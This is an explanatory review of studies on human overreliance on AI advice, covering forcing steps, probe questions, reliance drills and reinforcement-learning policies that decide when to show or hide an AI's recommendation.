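Some people saw the advice at once, some had to answer first, some got a random mix of designs, and some had no AI. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between shifts with and without a countdown timer. Once they had worked against the clock, they tended to keep up the pace without it. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without:

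| | Score (no timer) | Time per puzzle | Overreliance | Score (timer) | Time per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 s | – | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Advice at once | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Answer first | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 76 s | 50% | 0.73 | 54 s | 44% |

Without a timer, the three AI designs did not differ significantly. With a timer, answering first reduced overreliance but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and scores per puzzle were about the same. In 20 minutes, someone who saw the advice at once would treat about 29 aliens and earn about 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 and earn about 17. Uniform forcing would therefore be a poor choice for a busy emergency room, unless a wrong treatment did much more harm than a delayed one.

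Swaroop and colleagues then split people into two equal groups by how much they overrelied, and only the group that overrelied less achieved complementarity. This is partly true by definition, since accepting the AI's mistakes lowers a person's score. But the pattern largely held when the researchers grouped people by their overreliance in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half.

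Overreliance in the first half also predicted overreliance in the second. The published statistics imply that roughly two thirds of people were in the same group in both halves, compared with half by chance. A system that sorted people this way would still treat about a third of them wrongly.

The best argument for making only some users answer first comes from the hard puzzles. Among people who got the random mix of designs and worked under time pressure, heavy reliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice right away and 70% when they answered first. Light reliers were about equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice right away. This analysis was exploratory, though, and probably included only about two dozen heavy reliers.

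### Two wrong answers as a test

In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tried a way to adapt to each person without waiting half a session. They used probe questions, for which the system has the right answer but deliberately recommends a wrong one to see whether the person accepts it.

In the first experiment, 147 people solved the same kind of alien puzzles under time pressure. During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle was a probe, starting with the third. Each person got one of four kinds of probe, either easy or hard, with the advice shown either at once or after a first answer. Easy probes separated people who relied heavily on the advice from those who relied on it lightly significantly better than hard probes did, probably because even careful people may accept wrong advice on a hard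 puzzle. The timing of the advice made no significant difference.

Swaroop and colleagues could classify people as relying heavily or lightly on the AI with 92% accuracy after two probes, which took about six minutes to reach. Adding response times, personality scores or how often people followed the AI in general did not improve accuracy.

The 92% figure is uncertain, though, because it seems to come from the people who got the best kind of probe, an easy puzzle with advice after a first answer. They made up about a quarter of the sample, or fewer than 40 people, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

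The researchers also checked the probes against people's overreliance during the first half of the session, which seems to have included the probes. At the pace people worked, roughly half of the wrong or second-best advice they saw in those ten minutes would have come from probes. This overlap makes the classification look more accurate than it would be for later behaviour. In the 2024 experiments, even a full ten minutes of behaviour correctly predicted the next ten for only about two thirds of people.

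Two probes can work this well only if people accept either nearly all wrong advice or almost none. If heavy reliers accepted 70% of the wrong advice on probes and light reliers accepted 30%, two probes would classify only 70% of people correctly. The researchers also split people at the midpoint, so half of even a very careful group would count as heavy reliers.

### Matching the help to the person

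Swaroop and colleagues used data from the 2024 study to choose a policy for each group. They considered eight situations, defined by the type of user, the difficulty of the puzzle and whether the AI was certain. For each situation, they chose the kind of help that had led to significantly higher accuracy, or the faster kind if accuracy was similar. Where the choice was still unclear, they simulated candidate policies by drawing on past participants' results in the same situation.

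| AI's certainty | Puzzle | Heavy reliers | Light reliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Easy | Advice at once | Answer first, then advice |
| Certain | Hard | Advice at once | Advice at once |
| Uncertain | Easy | No advice | Advice at once |
| Uncertain | Hard | No advice | Advice at once |

Withholding advice is the extreme form of forcing, because the person has to do all the thinking. The policy for heavy reliers used no milder form. Light reliers had to answer before seeing the advice only when the puzzle was easy and the AI was confident, a situation that would not set off an uncertainty trigger. In the earlier data, light reliers had been marginally more accurate on easy puzzles when they answered first.

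The second experiment tested these policies on 526 people. After two easy probes, the software classified each person and then gave them their own group's policy, the other group's policy, advice at once on every puzzle, or a random mix. The scores below are in points out of 100 above or below the AI's own score:

| What people got | Heavy reliers | Time per puzzle | Light reliers | Time per puzzle | Everyone | Time per puzzle |
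|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group's policy | +3 | 32.5 s | +5 | 50.6 s | +4 | 42.2 s |
| Other group's policy | −3 | 37.5 s | +8 | 39.8 s | +3 | 38.7 s |
| Advice at once | −3 | 31.0 s | +9 | 43.5 s | +4 | 38.1 s |
| Random mix | −10 | 39.1 s | +9 | 48.6 s | 0 | 44.1 s |

Personalisation helped only the people who relied heavily on the AI. They scored significantly higher with the policy personalised for them than with any alternative, and they were almost as fast as when they saw the advice immediately. For people who relied on the AI less, accuracy did not differ significantly between policies, but their personalised policy made them about seven seconds slower per puzzle than seeing the advice immediately. Across all participants, personalised help did not improve accuracy compared with simply showing the advice.

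The table also suggests that the system may not have needed to identify the heavy reliers. Light reliers who got the other group's policy, the one designed for heavy reliers, did well with it. If everyone had received that policy, these figures imply an average of about +6 at 37 seconds per puzzle, which is better and faster than any of the four conditions tested. This is only a calculation, because nobody ran that comparison, but it suggests that most of the benefit came from hiding advice at the right moments.

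The software could find those moments because it had information that no deployed system has. Swaroop and colleagues defined the AI as uncertain when its recommendation was wrong, and as certain when its recommendation was the best or second-best. They acknowledge that a real model's uncertainty estimates may not be this accurate. The calibrated trigger described earlier, with a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 37%, would hide 13 of the 20 wrong answers in every 100, but also about 30 of the 80 right ones. People working against the clock scored far lower without AI than with it, so hiding those 30 right answers could easily lower scores more than hiding the 13 wrong ones would raise them.

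Knowing how much a user relies on the AI would probably matter more with an imperfect trigger like this. People who rely on it heavily gain more each time the system hides a wrong output, so the trigger might still help them while harming those who seldom rely on it.

### Can a questionnaire do the same job?

A questionnaire would be simpler than a probe, and it would not mislead anyone. Buçinca and colleagues found some differences by Need for Cognition in the meal experiment, and *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several studies in which people who scored higher on this trait overrelied less. Some researchers have built policies around it.

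But the link between Need for Cognition and reliance on AI is weak and inconsistent. In the 2024 alien experiments, neither Need for Cognition nor any of the five standard personality traits significantly predicted overreliance. In the 2025 study, people who relied heavily on AI had significantly lower Need for Cognition in the first experiment but not in the second. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that Need for Cognition did not predict how often people chose to use AI, although their general attitude towards AI did.

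Another questionnaire measures actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider different opinions. Heavy reliers scored significantly lower on it in the second 2025 experiment, and Swaroop and colleagues suggested including it in future work. But in Ghosh and colleagues' study of AI-written plans, people with higher scores gave less accurate feedback.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Across three experiments, a difference of one standard deviation in Need for Cognition, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top sixth, changed the chance of being persuaded by only 3.9 percentage points. A general questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion was no better at predicting who would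 be persuaded. People who said they knew more about the subject were no harder to persuade.

People's confidence in their answer to a particular question mattered much more. When people started with the right answer, the chatbot talked them out of it an estimated 82% of the time if they were 50% confident, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. An answer-first step could include asking people how sure they are. But confidence is a poor guide to who needs help, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

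### A trait or a state

Weak questionnaire results make sense if overreliance depends on the situation as well as the person. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people's beliefs about AI affected how often they asked for advice, but reliance on the advice was largely unrelated to their attitudes, habits or demographics. The paper suggests that reliance may depend on how people judge the advice at the time.

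The alien experiments suggest that overreliance is partly a trait and partly a state. Each person's overreliance was fairly consistent within a session, but time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice right away.

In the first 2024 experiment, people's behaviour in the opening shift predicted whether they would overrely in the remaining three shifts when the opening shift had a timer, but not when it had no timer. With only 41 people in that comparison, the researchers could have missed a moderate link, but the result suggests that a system should not assume that someone who is careful without time pressure will be careful under it.

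Motivation may also play a part. In both 2025 experiments, heavy reliers reported less effort and less choice about doing the task. Someone bored by alien puzzles might be careful with their own tax return. Swaroop and colleagues therefore argue that a system should measure overreliance again for each new task. They did not test the same people on another day or with a different task, so it is unknown how long a classification remains useful.

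A system could detect changes like these by asking people after each decision how much they trust the AI, a signal that *Adjust for Trust* (2025) examines. But what people say may not match what they do. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned that a chatbot had been wrong in four conversations in a row. They later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet it still persuaded them 61% of the time in the fifth conversation, about a question they had been unsure of.

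### Watching how people work

A system could also look for signs of overreliance in how people use it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted believable errors in the chatbot's answers and measured how much each person's final work reflected them.

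In the trip-planning task, heavy reliers typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Light reliers did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot. In the ranking task, heavy reliers went back to the chatbot's answer for each item, while light reliers read it and finished the ranking on their own.

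A trigger based on these signs could interrupt someone who was pasting long passages without reading them, and it would not need to show them false information. But Liu and colleagues found different signs in different tasks, sometimes in groups of fewer than ten people, and they did not test a live trigger. Frequent pasting is also sensible when the chatbot is right. Developers would still need planted or known errors to learn which habits indicate overreliance in a new product, although they could collect that data from volunteers.

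### Is it acceptable to show people false advice?

Probes deceive the people the system is supposed to help. Someone might act on the false advice, which would do no real damage in an alien puzzle but could in a medical diagnosis. Someone who discovers the deception might also stop trusting good advice.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) argues that organisations should use such tests anyway, with safeguards. It compares them to the fake scam emails that companies send to see whether employees will click on a link. In its main example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and occasionally inserts a small medical error. The software stops emails from going out during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills if something urgent happens. Afterwards, investigators explain what happened and correct any harm. The paper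 only proposes these drills and outlines how a trial might work.

Telling people in advance that some advice will be deliberately wrong makes the practice more honest. Jones and colleagues said in their consent form that the study involved some deception, and promised a full explanation afterwards. An employer could likewise warn staff without saying when the wrong advice will appear. However, people who expect a trick may start rejecting correct advice. They may also check more carefully than usual, so the probe could miss those who normally overrely.

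Debriefing has a similar drawback. Telling someone immediately that they accepted a false answer prevents them from acting on it and may teach them to be more careful. But it also changes the behaviour the probe was meant to measure and makes the next probe less surprising. Hunter and colleagues also worry that employees may become anxious if they think they could be tricked at any moment. Such anxiety seems more likely if managers use the results to judge staff than if the software only uses them to adjust how much help it shows.

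The safest option is to use probes only in training. Hunter and colleagues consider this restriction essential where a mistake could be catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands on paid testers was similar. A hospital could use old cases in which the AI made a mistake and doctors later established the right answer. This would put no current patient at risk and would test people on the kinds of error the AI actually makes. But doctors would know that the patients were not real, as Swaroop and colleagues point out, and might behave differently.

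If probes were rare enough to be safe in real work, measuring overreliance would be slow. Hunter and colleagues suggest inserting an error in perhaps one in every thousand emails, whereas the alien experiment used a probe in every fourth puzzle. A doctor who sent 20 AI-drafted emails a day would take about 100 working days to see two probes. If overreliance changes with workload and mood, the result would be out of date long before the system could use it.

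## What do policies learned by reinforcement learning do?

Swaroop and colleagues built their policies for heavy and light reliers mostly by hand. Building policies this way becomes impractical as the number of situations and kinds of help grows, so some researchers use software to compare the options.

Reinforcement learning trains software on the results of choices made by the software itself or by someone else. At each step, the software observes a situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, which is higher for better results. Over many steps, it learns a policy that should earn as much reward as possible. When the software chooses how to help someone make decisions, the state might describe the case, the AI's advice and the person. The action is the kind of help the software gives, and the reward might be 1 for a correct decision and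 0 for a wrong one.

Training a policy on live users would mean testing bad kinds of help on real decisions. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from stored records of people who received different kinds of help. Developers can then inspect the policy before anyone uses it. However, the records provide little evidence about combinations of situation and help that rarely occurred.

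In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on more than a thousand people. The study has since appeared in ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction, according to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS).

### The task and the 64 states

Participants read about fictional people and chose the better of two sets of exercises for each. For example, Daniel is a 31-year-old cook who wants to become more flexible and lose weight. One set contains pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other contains running, dancing and rope skipping. The first is better because it suits his flexibility goal. An expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement, chose the correct answers.

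A simulated AI recommended one of the sets and gave a reason. When the recommendation was wrong, the reason was true but irrelevant, for example that running would make Daniel work as hard as he can.

The software described each question with five variables:

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Person's Need for Cognition, from four questionnaire items | High or low |
| What makes one set better | Intensity, goal, medical condition or safety |
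| The AI's recommendation | Right or wrong |
| Person's accuracy so far on questions of this type | Above or below 60% |
| Person's accuracy on three opening questions without help | Above or below 50% |

One variable has four values and the others have two, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each state, the software could take one of four actions:

- give no help
- show the AI's explanation without its recommendation
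- show both the recommendation and the explanation
- show both only if the person clicked a button

Help on demand was one of the forcing designs in the meal experiment. Showing only the explanation has a similar purpose, because people have to work out the answer themselves. The software could not make people answer first or wait.

### How the software learned

The reward combined two goals:

*r* = (1 − λ)*p* + λ*d*

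Here *p* is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and *d* is 1 if the person later answers a test question of the same type correctly without help and 0 if not. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the current decision counts, to 1, where only later learning counts. With λ = 0.5, the reward is 0.5 if the person gets the current question right but the later one wrong.

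To collect the records, Buçinca and colleagues had 142 people answer 33 questions each. Help was available on 24 of these, and the AI was wrong on six of those 24. The software chose the kind of help at random, though it chose "no help" less often than the other options. Without random assignment, careful people might have received one kind of help more often, making it look better than it was.

The researchers then used Q-learning, which keeps a table with a value, *Q*, for every combination of state and action. After each recorded answer, it updates one value:

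*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

In this formula, *s* is the state, *a* is the action and *s*′ is the state at the next question. The learning rate, α, controls how far each update moves the value. The discount factor, γ, controls the weight given to later results, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the value of the best action at the next question.

Suppose the table gives help on demand a value of 0.60 in some state, and a person in that state receives it and answers correctly. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0, the new value is

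0.60 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.60) = 0.64

A wrong answer would have lowered the value from 0.60 to 0.54. If γ were 0.99 and the best action at the next question had a value of 0.70, a correct answer would have raised the value to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 0.70 − 0.60), or about 0.71.

The software went through the records 200 times, making smaller updates on each pass. The finished policy takes the action with the highest value in each state. Buçinca and colleagues trained one policy for accuracy (λ = 0, γ = 0) and one for learning (λ = 1, γ = 0.99). For a later experiment they added a combined policy (λ = 0.5, γ = 0).

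With λ and γ both at zero, each value moves towards the share of people who answered correctly in that state with that kind of help, and the policy picks the kind with the highest value.

In those records, the 142 people made 3,408 decisions with help potentially available, and these had to cover 256 combinations of state and action. When the AI was wrong, there were only about seven decisions per combination on average. If one kind of help led to the right answer 60% of the time and another 40%, comparing seven decisions with each would identify the better one only a little more than three times out of four. The policy's choice in any single state could therefore be due to chance, but a pattern across many states is more reliable.

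### What the policies chose

One pattern recurred in the accuracy policy. When the AI was right, the policy mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation, and sometimes the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, it usually withheld help from people with high Need for Cognition. For people with low Need for Cognition, it sometimes gave no help and sometimes offered help on demand.

The two actions were nearly the same for low scorers. In the stored records, low scorers clicked to see the advice only 21% of the time when it was available on demand, compared with 52% for high scorers. Most low scorers given a button therefore answered without seeing the AI's mistake.

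This also suggests that on-demand help, as a forcing step, may reduce overreliance partly because people never look at the advice, which would mean they miss good advice too. The accuracy policy had in effect learned when to hide the AI's answer. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the later version of the paper, acknowledges that the policy succeeded by making reliance on wrong advice unlikely, not by making people think harder.

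The learning policy often showed only the explanation to people who scored low on Need for Cognition, while for high scorers, showing the recommendation with its explanation was a good choice. To test whether Need for Cognition explained this difference, the researchers shuffled the high and low labels among participants 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. Only 0.2% of the shuffled datasets produced a difference as large as the real one.

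For the accuracy policy, the figure was 10%, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance. A system that aims only for accuracy may not need the questionnaire. The experiments did not test this directly, because everyone who received a learned policy got the one for their own group.

### Two experiments with new participants

In the first experiment, 316 people answered 21 questions with help. For some, the help was chosen by the accuracy policy, for some it was chosen by the learning policy, and some always saw the recommendation and explanation. The second experiment had 964 people and 15 questions with help. It added the combined policy, explanations alone on every question, and a kind of help chosen at random for each question.

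| Correct decisions | Experiment 1, high Need for Cognition | Experiment 1, low | Experiment 2, high | Experiment 2, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Combined policy | – | – | 72% | 73% |
| Learning policy | 66% | 68% | 67% | 68% |
| Recommendation and explanation every time | 67% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
| Explanation alone every time | – | – | 69% | 70% |
| Random help | – | – | 68% | 68% |
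| AI alone | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

The accuracy policy was significantly better than always showing the recommendation and explanation in both groups and both experiments, by 5 to 10 percentage points. In the second experiment, it also significantly outperformed explanations alone and random help. Random help gave people just as much variety, yet they did no better than with the same help every time, so the gain came from matching the help to the question.

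Complementarity is less certain. Harvard SEAS writes that it appeared "in many cases", but Buçinca and colleagues report it in two of the four comparisons, for high scorers in the first experiment and low scorers in the second. In both cases, people with the accuracy policy beat the AI by about four points. The published tests found these leads significant, but they look fragile because the averages have standard errors of about three points.

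### Learning, trust and effort

Improving people's skills was harder. After answering questions with help, participants took a test without it. In the first experiment, low scorers got 66% right after the learning policy and 56% after the accuracy policy, a significant difference. But low scorers who had always seen the recommendation got 64%, so the learning policy was not clearly better than ordinary help. High scorers learned about the same amount with every design.

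The second experiment did not reproduce the effect. Low scorers got 62% after either policy. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people had less chance to learn, since this experiment had 15 questions with help instead of 21. The original difference may also have been partly luck, as the first test had only six questions.

Low scorers learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations (66% against 58% on the final test), but they also overrelied on the AI more. When the AI was wrong, they chose the wrong exercises 76% of the time with explanations alone, compared with 59% when they also saw recommendations.

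This result fits poorly with the idea that overreliance comes only from a lack of thought. People may have thought about the misleading explanation and found it convincing, like the students who answered first and then gave in to a persuasive wrong reply. The study's design could also have produced the result, because each explanation praised one exercise and so hinted at the AI's choice.

The ratings show no sign that adapting the help annoyed people. In the first experiment, high scorers trusted the AI more with the accuracy policy than when they always saw recommendations (3.76 versus 3.19 on a five-point scale). They rated the task as slightly less mentally demanding (2.94 versus 3.08), but the difference was not significant. The second experiment found no significant differences in trust, enjoyment or mental demand.

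High scorers believed they had learned more with the accuracy policy than with constant recommendations (3.92 against 3.56), but their test scores were 63% in both conditions. Trust was also a poor guide to whether people were using the AI well. Among low scorers in the first experiment, those who trusted the AI more tended to overrely on it more (correlation 0.44).

### The software knew when the AI was wrong

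In the experiments, one of the state variables was whether the AI's recommendation was correct, although Harvard SEAS describes it as how confident the AI model is. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that using correctness is unrealistic and say they did it to keep other factors from confounding the results.

Each question had only two options, so a system that could detect when its recommendation was wrong could recommend the other option and be right every time, without the person's help. The experiments therefore test how people respond to well-timed help, but they provide little evidence about whether software can time it well.

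The first experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a weaker signal. High scorers got 59% of answers right without AI. People who saw a wrong recommendation with its explanation got about 37% right. If this was also true of high scorers, those who always saw recommendations must have got about 79% right when the recommendation was correct, because they got 67% right overall. Hiding a wrong recommendation would then raise their chance of a right answer by 22 percentage points, and hiding a correct one would lower it by 20.

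| What the system can detect | Wrong recommendations hidden | Right recommendations hidden | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it always shows them | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| Every error and no false alarms | 100% | 0% | 73% |
| As much as the imperfect trigger described earlier | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| As much as the calibrated trigger set at 70% confidence | 65% | 37% | 66% |

The estimate for perfect detection is close to the 75% that high scorers achieved. With an imperfect trigger, most of the gain disappears, and with the calibrated trigger it becomes a small loss.

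Unlike a fixed rule, a learned policy trained on the AI's real confidence could learn from the results whether hiding low-confidence answers helped. If that signal were as weak as the calibrated trigger, about 59% of the flagged answers would be right. People would score about 62% on the flagged questions if they saw the recommendations and 59% if they didn't, so the policy should learn to keep showing them. It would avoid the loss from hiding recommendations but gain nothing from adapting.

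The system also needed to know right away whether the person had answered each question correctly, so that it could update their record on that type of question. A doctor might wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right. According to the later version of the paper, the record would still be useful in such cases but would change more slowly.

### Looking one question ahead

The later version argues for full reinforcement learning over simpler methods because the effects of help can build up over time. For example, someone who receives no help on several questions in a row may become more independent, or may stop expecting help and lose interest. But the accuracy policy has a discount factor of zero, so it ignores any effect on later questions.

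Ignoring future rewards (γ = 0) is reasonable if each decision has no effect on later ones, but it would be a serious weakness if forcing steps become less effective with repetition. To account for that decline, the state would have to include something like the number of recent interruptions, and γ would have to be above zero. Learning the policy would also require many more records, because each extra two-valued variable doubles the number of states.

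The experiments did not compare the learned policies with forcing on every question, which is the comparison that matters most for targeted forcing. No condition made people answer first or wait on every question, or hid every recommendation behind a button. The closest condition showed explanations alone on every question, and the accuracy policy beat it by six or seven points. But explanations alone increased overreliance among low scorers, so they are a poor substitute for a forcing step that works. Buçinca and colleagues also did not report how long people took with each policy, so we don't know whether any policy saved time.

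### Learning about one person as they work

The exercise policies were learned from other people's records. In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead built Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and adapts while they work. It uses contextual bandits, a simpler kind of reinforcement learning that treats each decision separately. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler facing several machines has to balance trying each one against playing the one that has paid best so far.

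In Modiste, the machines are kinds of help, such as no help, a model's prediction, or the distribution of several annotators' answers. At first, the tool assumes a 50% chance of error with each kind. One version, which uses a method called nearest neighbours, then works as follows:

1. A new question comes in, and the tool finds the most similar questions this person has already answered.
2. It calculates how often the person was wrong on those questions with each kind of help.
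3. It chooses the kind with the lowest error rate, but gives some preference to kinds it has not tried much.
4. It checks the person's answer and adds the result to its records.

If someone got three out of five similar biology questions wrong when working alone, but only one out of five wrong when shown a language model's answer, Modiste would probably show the model's answer next time. A second version, LinUCB, estimates the error rate as a linear function of the question's features. It generally did worse, perhaps because the real relationship was not linear.

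Bhatt and colleagues first tested Modiste on simulated people based on the results of 20 real ones. It helped most when a person needed different kinds of help on different questions. For such people, the nearest-neighbour version ended an image task with an error rate 8 points above the best possible, compared with 15 points for a policy based on the majority choice across ten people and 27 points for the best single kind of help. When a person did equally well with every kind of help, personalisation made no difference, as expected.

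The researchers then tested it on 80 real people. Thirty of them identified animals in 100 images. The researchers had degraded some of the images so that people should do best on birds without help, on deer and cats with the model's prediction, and on horses and frogs with the annotators' answers. The nearest-neighbour version led to significantly fewer errors than every alternative.

That is an impressive result for a tool with so little data, but each design had only five participants, and the comparison used only their last ten images, which excludes the mistakes people made while the tool was still trying out different kinds of help. The researchers degraded the same kinds of image for everyone, so the best policy was probably similar for everyone. The result therefore shows that software can quickly learn which help works, but it is weaker evidence that different people need different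 help.

The other 50 people answered 60 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. They could get answers from an early version of GPT-3.5, which was good at all of these subjects except mathematics. Both versions of Modiste were significantly better than no help but no better on average than always showing the model's answer. Most people were better off seeing the model's answers on nearly everything, so hiding them had little benefit. Modiste did learn to withhold the answers on mathematics from many of those who were good at the subject. Current models rarely fail at elementary mathematics, so personalisation might help even less if the experiment were repeated now.

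Modiste does not require knowing beforehand whether the AI is right, which was the exercise study's least realistic assumption, but it does require the correct answer immediately afterwards. It therefore suits training exercises with known answers better than live decisions, where having the answer that quickly would make the person's judgement unnecessary. Trying different kinds of help on a real patient could also be dangerous. Bhatt and colleagues did not include any forcing steps, and they warn that people may still follow the help blindly when it is wrong.

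### Including the cost of an interruption

Neither system counts the user's time or annoyance. If a forcing step improved accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, both would use it every time. The obvious solution is to subtract a cost from the reward:

*r* = *p* − *c* if the software interrupts the person, and *r* = *p* if it doesn't

Suppose people in some state are right 60% of the time with a plain recommendation and 64% of the time with a forcing step. If *c* is 0.03, forcing is worth 0.64 − 0.03 = 0.61, which is more than 0.60, so the policy will use it. If *c* is 0.05, forcing is worth only 0.59, so the policy will show the plain recommendation.

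This is the earlier decision rule in another form. The four-point difference already includes the errors the step corrects and the good advice it makes people abandon, so the software does not have to estimate *g* and *h* separately. Developers could give larger penalties to more serious mistakes. But someone still has to choose *c*, and the records have to include enough forced decisions in each state to measure a difference of a few points.

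Zhu and colleagues used a reward like this for their simulated maze assistant, which could estimate how forgetful a user was from fewer than 100 observed steps. That would be fast enough to adapt within a session if real people behaved like the simulated ones.

Helping can also do harm later. *When not to help* (2025) simulated a user who became less engaged when an AI gave too much advice, and who then ignored advice when it was needed. The planning method took later decisions into account and withheld advice on familiar problems so that the user would still listen on difficult ones. Over 100 steps, the user made 91% of decisions correctly, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The accuracy policy in the exercise study could not have found this strategy, because withholding advice has no benefit on the current question. However, the simulation assumed that too much advice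 reduces engagement and did not test this, so the result only shows what planning can do if the assumption is true.

Some methods account for how the person will respond to help. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), the person first makes a decision, and the software uses their confidence and other information to estimate how likely they are to accept advice that contradicts it. It then gives the advice only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks for that person and situation. Correct advice may not be worth giving to someone who would almost certainly reject it. Similarly, a forcing step may not be worth adding if the person is very unlikely to change their mind after thinking.

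*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) limits the number of interventions instead of penalizing each one. The assistant can override a chess player's move only a few times, and it uses models of human play learned from many games. The best move for a perfect player may be a bad choice for someone who can't follow it up. Suppose one move would win 80% of the time with perfect play but 45% of the time for this player, while another would win 60% of the time with perfect play and 55% for this player. If the assistant can intervene only once, it should recommend the second move. A limit like this could also suit cognitive forcing, since a hospital might find it easier to agree on five interruptions per shift than on how heavily to penalize each one.

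Learned policies are also harder to justify to the people they affect. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found nine systems that learned when or how to intervene and six that used rules or thresholds. It notes that people can inspect rules, but that rules tend to fail when conditions change. Learned policies can adapt to each person, but almost none of the reviewed work directly addressed what such a policy should be allowed to do, and to whom.

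The exercise policies are easier to check than most, since an expert could read all 64 entries before anyone used them. Deciding who should choose the reward is harder. In the first experiment, the policy that was best for low scorers' immediate accuracy left them with the lowest test scores afterwards. An employer might accept that trade-off more readily than a trainee would. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users should set the goals and decide whether the system can use personal information such as their Need for Cognition.

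## Does targeted intervention beat intervening every time?

A fair test of targeted forcing needs at least four groups of people doing the same task with the same AI. The first group gets no forcing, and the second gets the forcing step on every case. The third gets it only on cases that set off the trigger. The fourth gets it as often as the third, but on randomly chosen cases.

Comparison with a group that gets no forcing shows whether forcing works at all. In the trial of psychiatric decisions that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among people with low Need for Cognition. If researchers had compared only uniform and targeted versions of those designs, they might have found equal accuracy and wrongly concluded that targeting preserved a benefit.

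The random group shows whether the timing of interruptions matters. Interrupting people less often may help in itself, because they tire of the step less. If targeted forcing does better than uniform forcing but no better than random forcing, the trigger has added nothing. Su and colleagues similarly gave a comparison group a matched delay, which helped them separate the effect of engaging with a task from that of waiting.

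Researchers also have to measure accuracy, time, effort and annoyance in every group. Accuracy should cover all cases, including those without an interruption. It should also account for how hard each case is, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* says researchers often neglect. People's opinions of a step can't replace these measurements. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on AI-written plans, people thought considering how changing a key step would affect the outcome was more helpful than identifying an assumption, but those who identified an assumption overrelied on the AI least.

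A trial comparing targeted with uniform forcing may need very large groups. In the earlier worked example, the imperfect trigger scored 0.58 and uniform forcing 0.57. If each person made 30 decisions, a trial would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, even if everyone were equally skilled. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take only about 50 people per group. Targeting may therefore have lost some of the accuracy gain even when a small trial finds no significant difference.

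### Giving people more time when the AI is unsure

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports an older experiment that comes close to this design. People predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, with advice from an AI. The researchers first checked that more time helped by giving each of 47 people between 10 and 25 seconds per question, with no way to move on early. They had reversed some of the AI's correct predictions, and people disagreed with these 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

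The main experiment had 479 people and 40 questions. In the targeted groups, people had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was below 75% and 10 seconds otherwise. One of these groups also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high".

| Group | Seconds per question | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time on every question | About 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
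| Random times | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Times based on the AI's confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Times based on the AI's confidence, with the label | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups that had AI advice. Moving time to the doubtful questions alone barely helped, even on those questions. Adding the label significantly improved results when the AI was unsure and wrong. But no group saw the label with equal time on every question, so the label alone may have produced this gain.

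The trigger was also fairly weak. The AI was right on 60% of all questions and 70% of those where it was confident, so it must have been right on about 50% of the rest. The trigger therefore had a hit rate of about 63% and a false-alarm rate of about 42%, similar to the calibrated trigger set at 70% confidence in the earlier example.

People in the targeted group without the label also agreed with the AI less often on questions where it was confident (84%, versus 88% for both constant and random times). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending longer on the AI's least reliable answers made it seem worse than it was.

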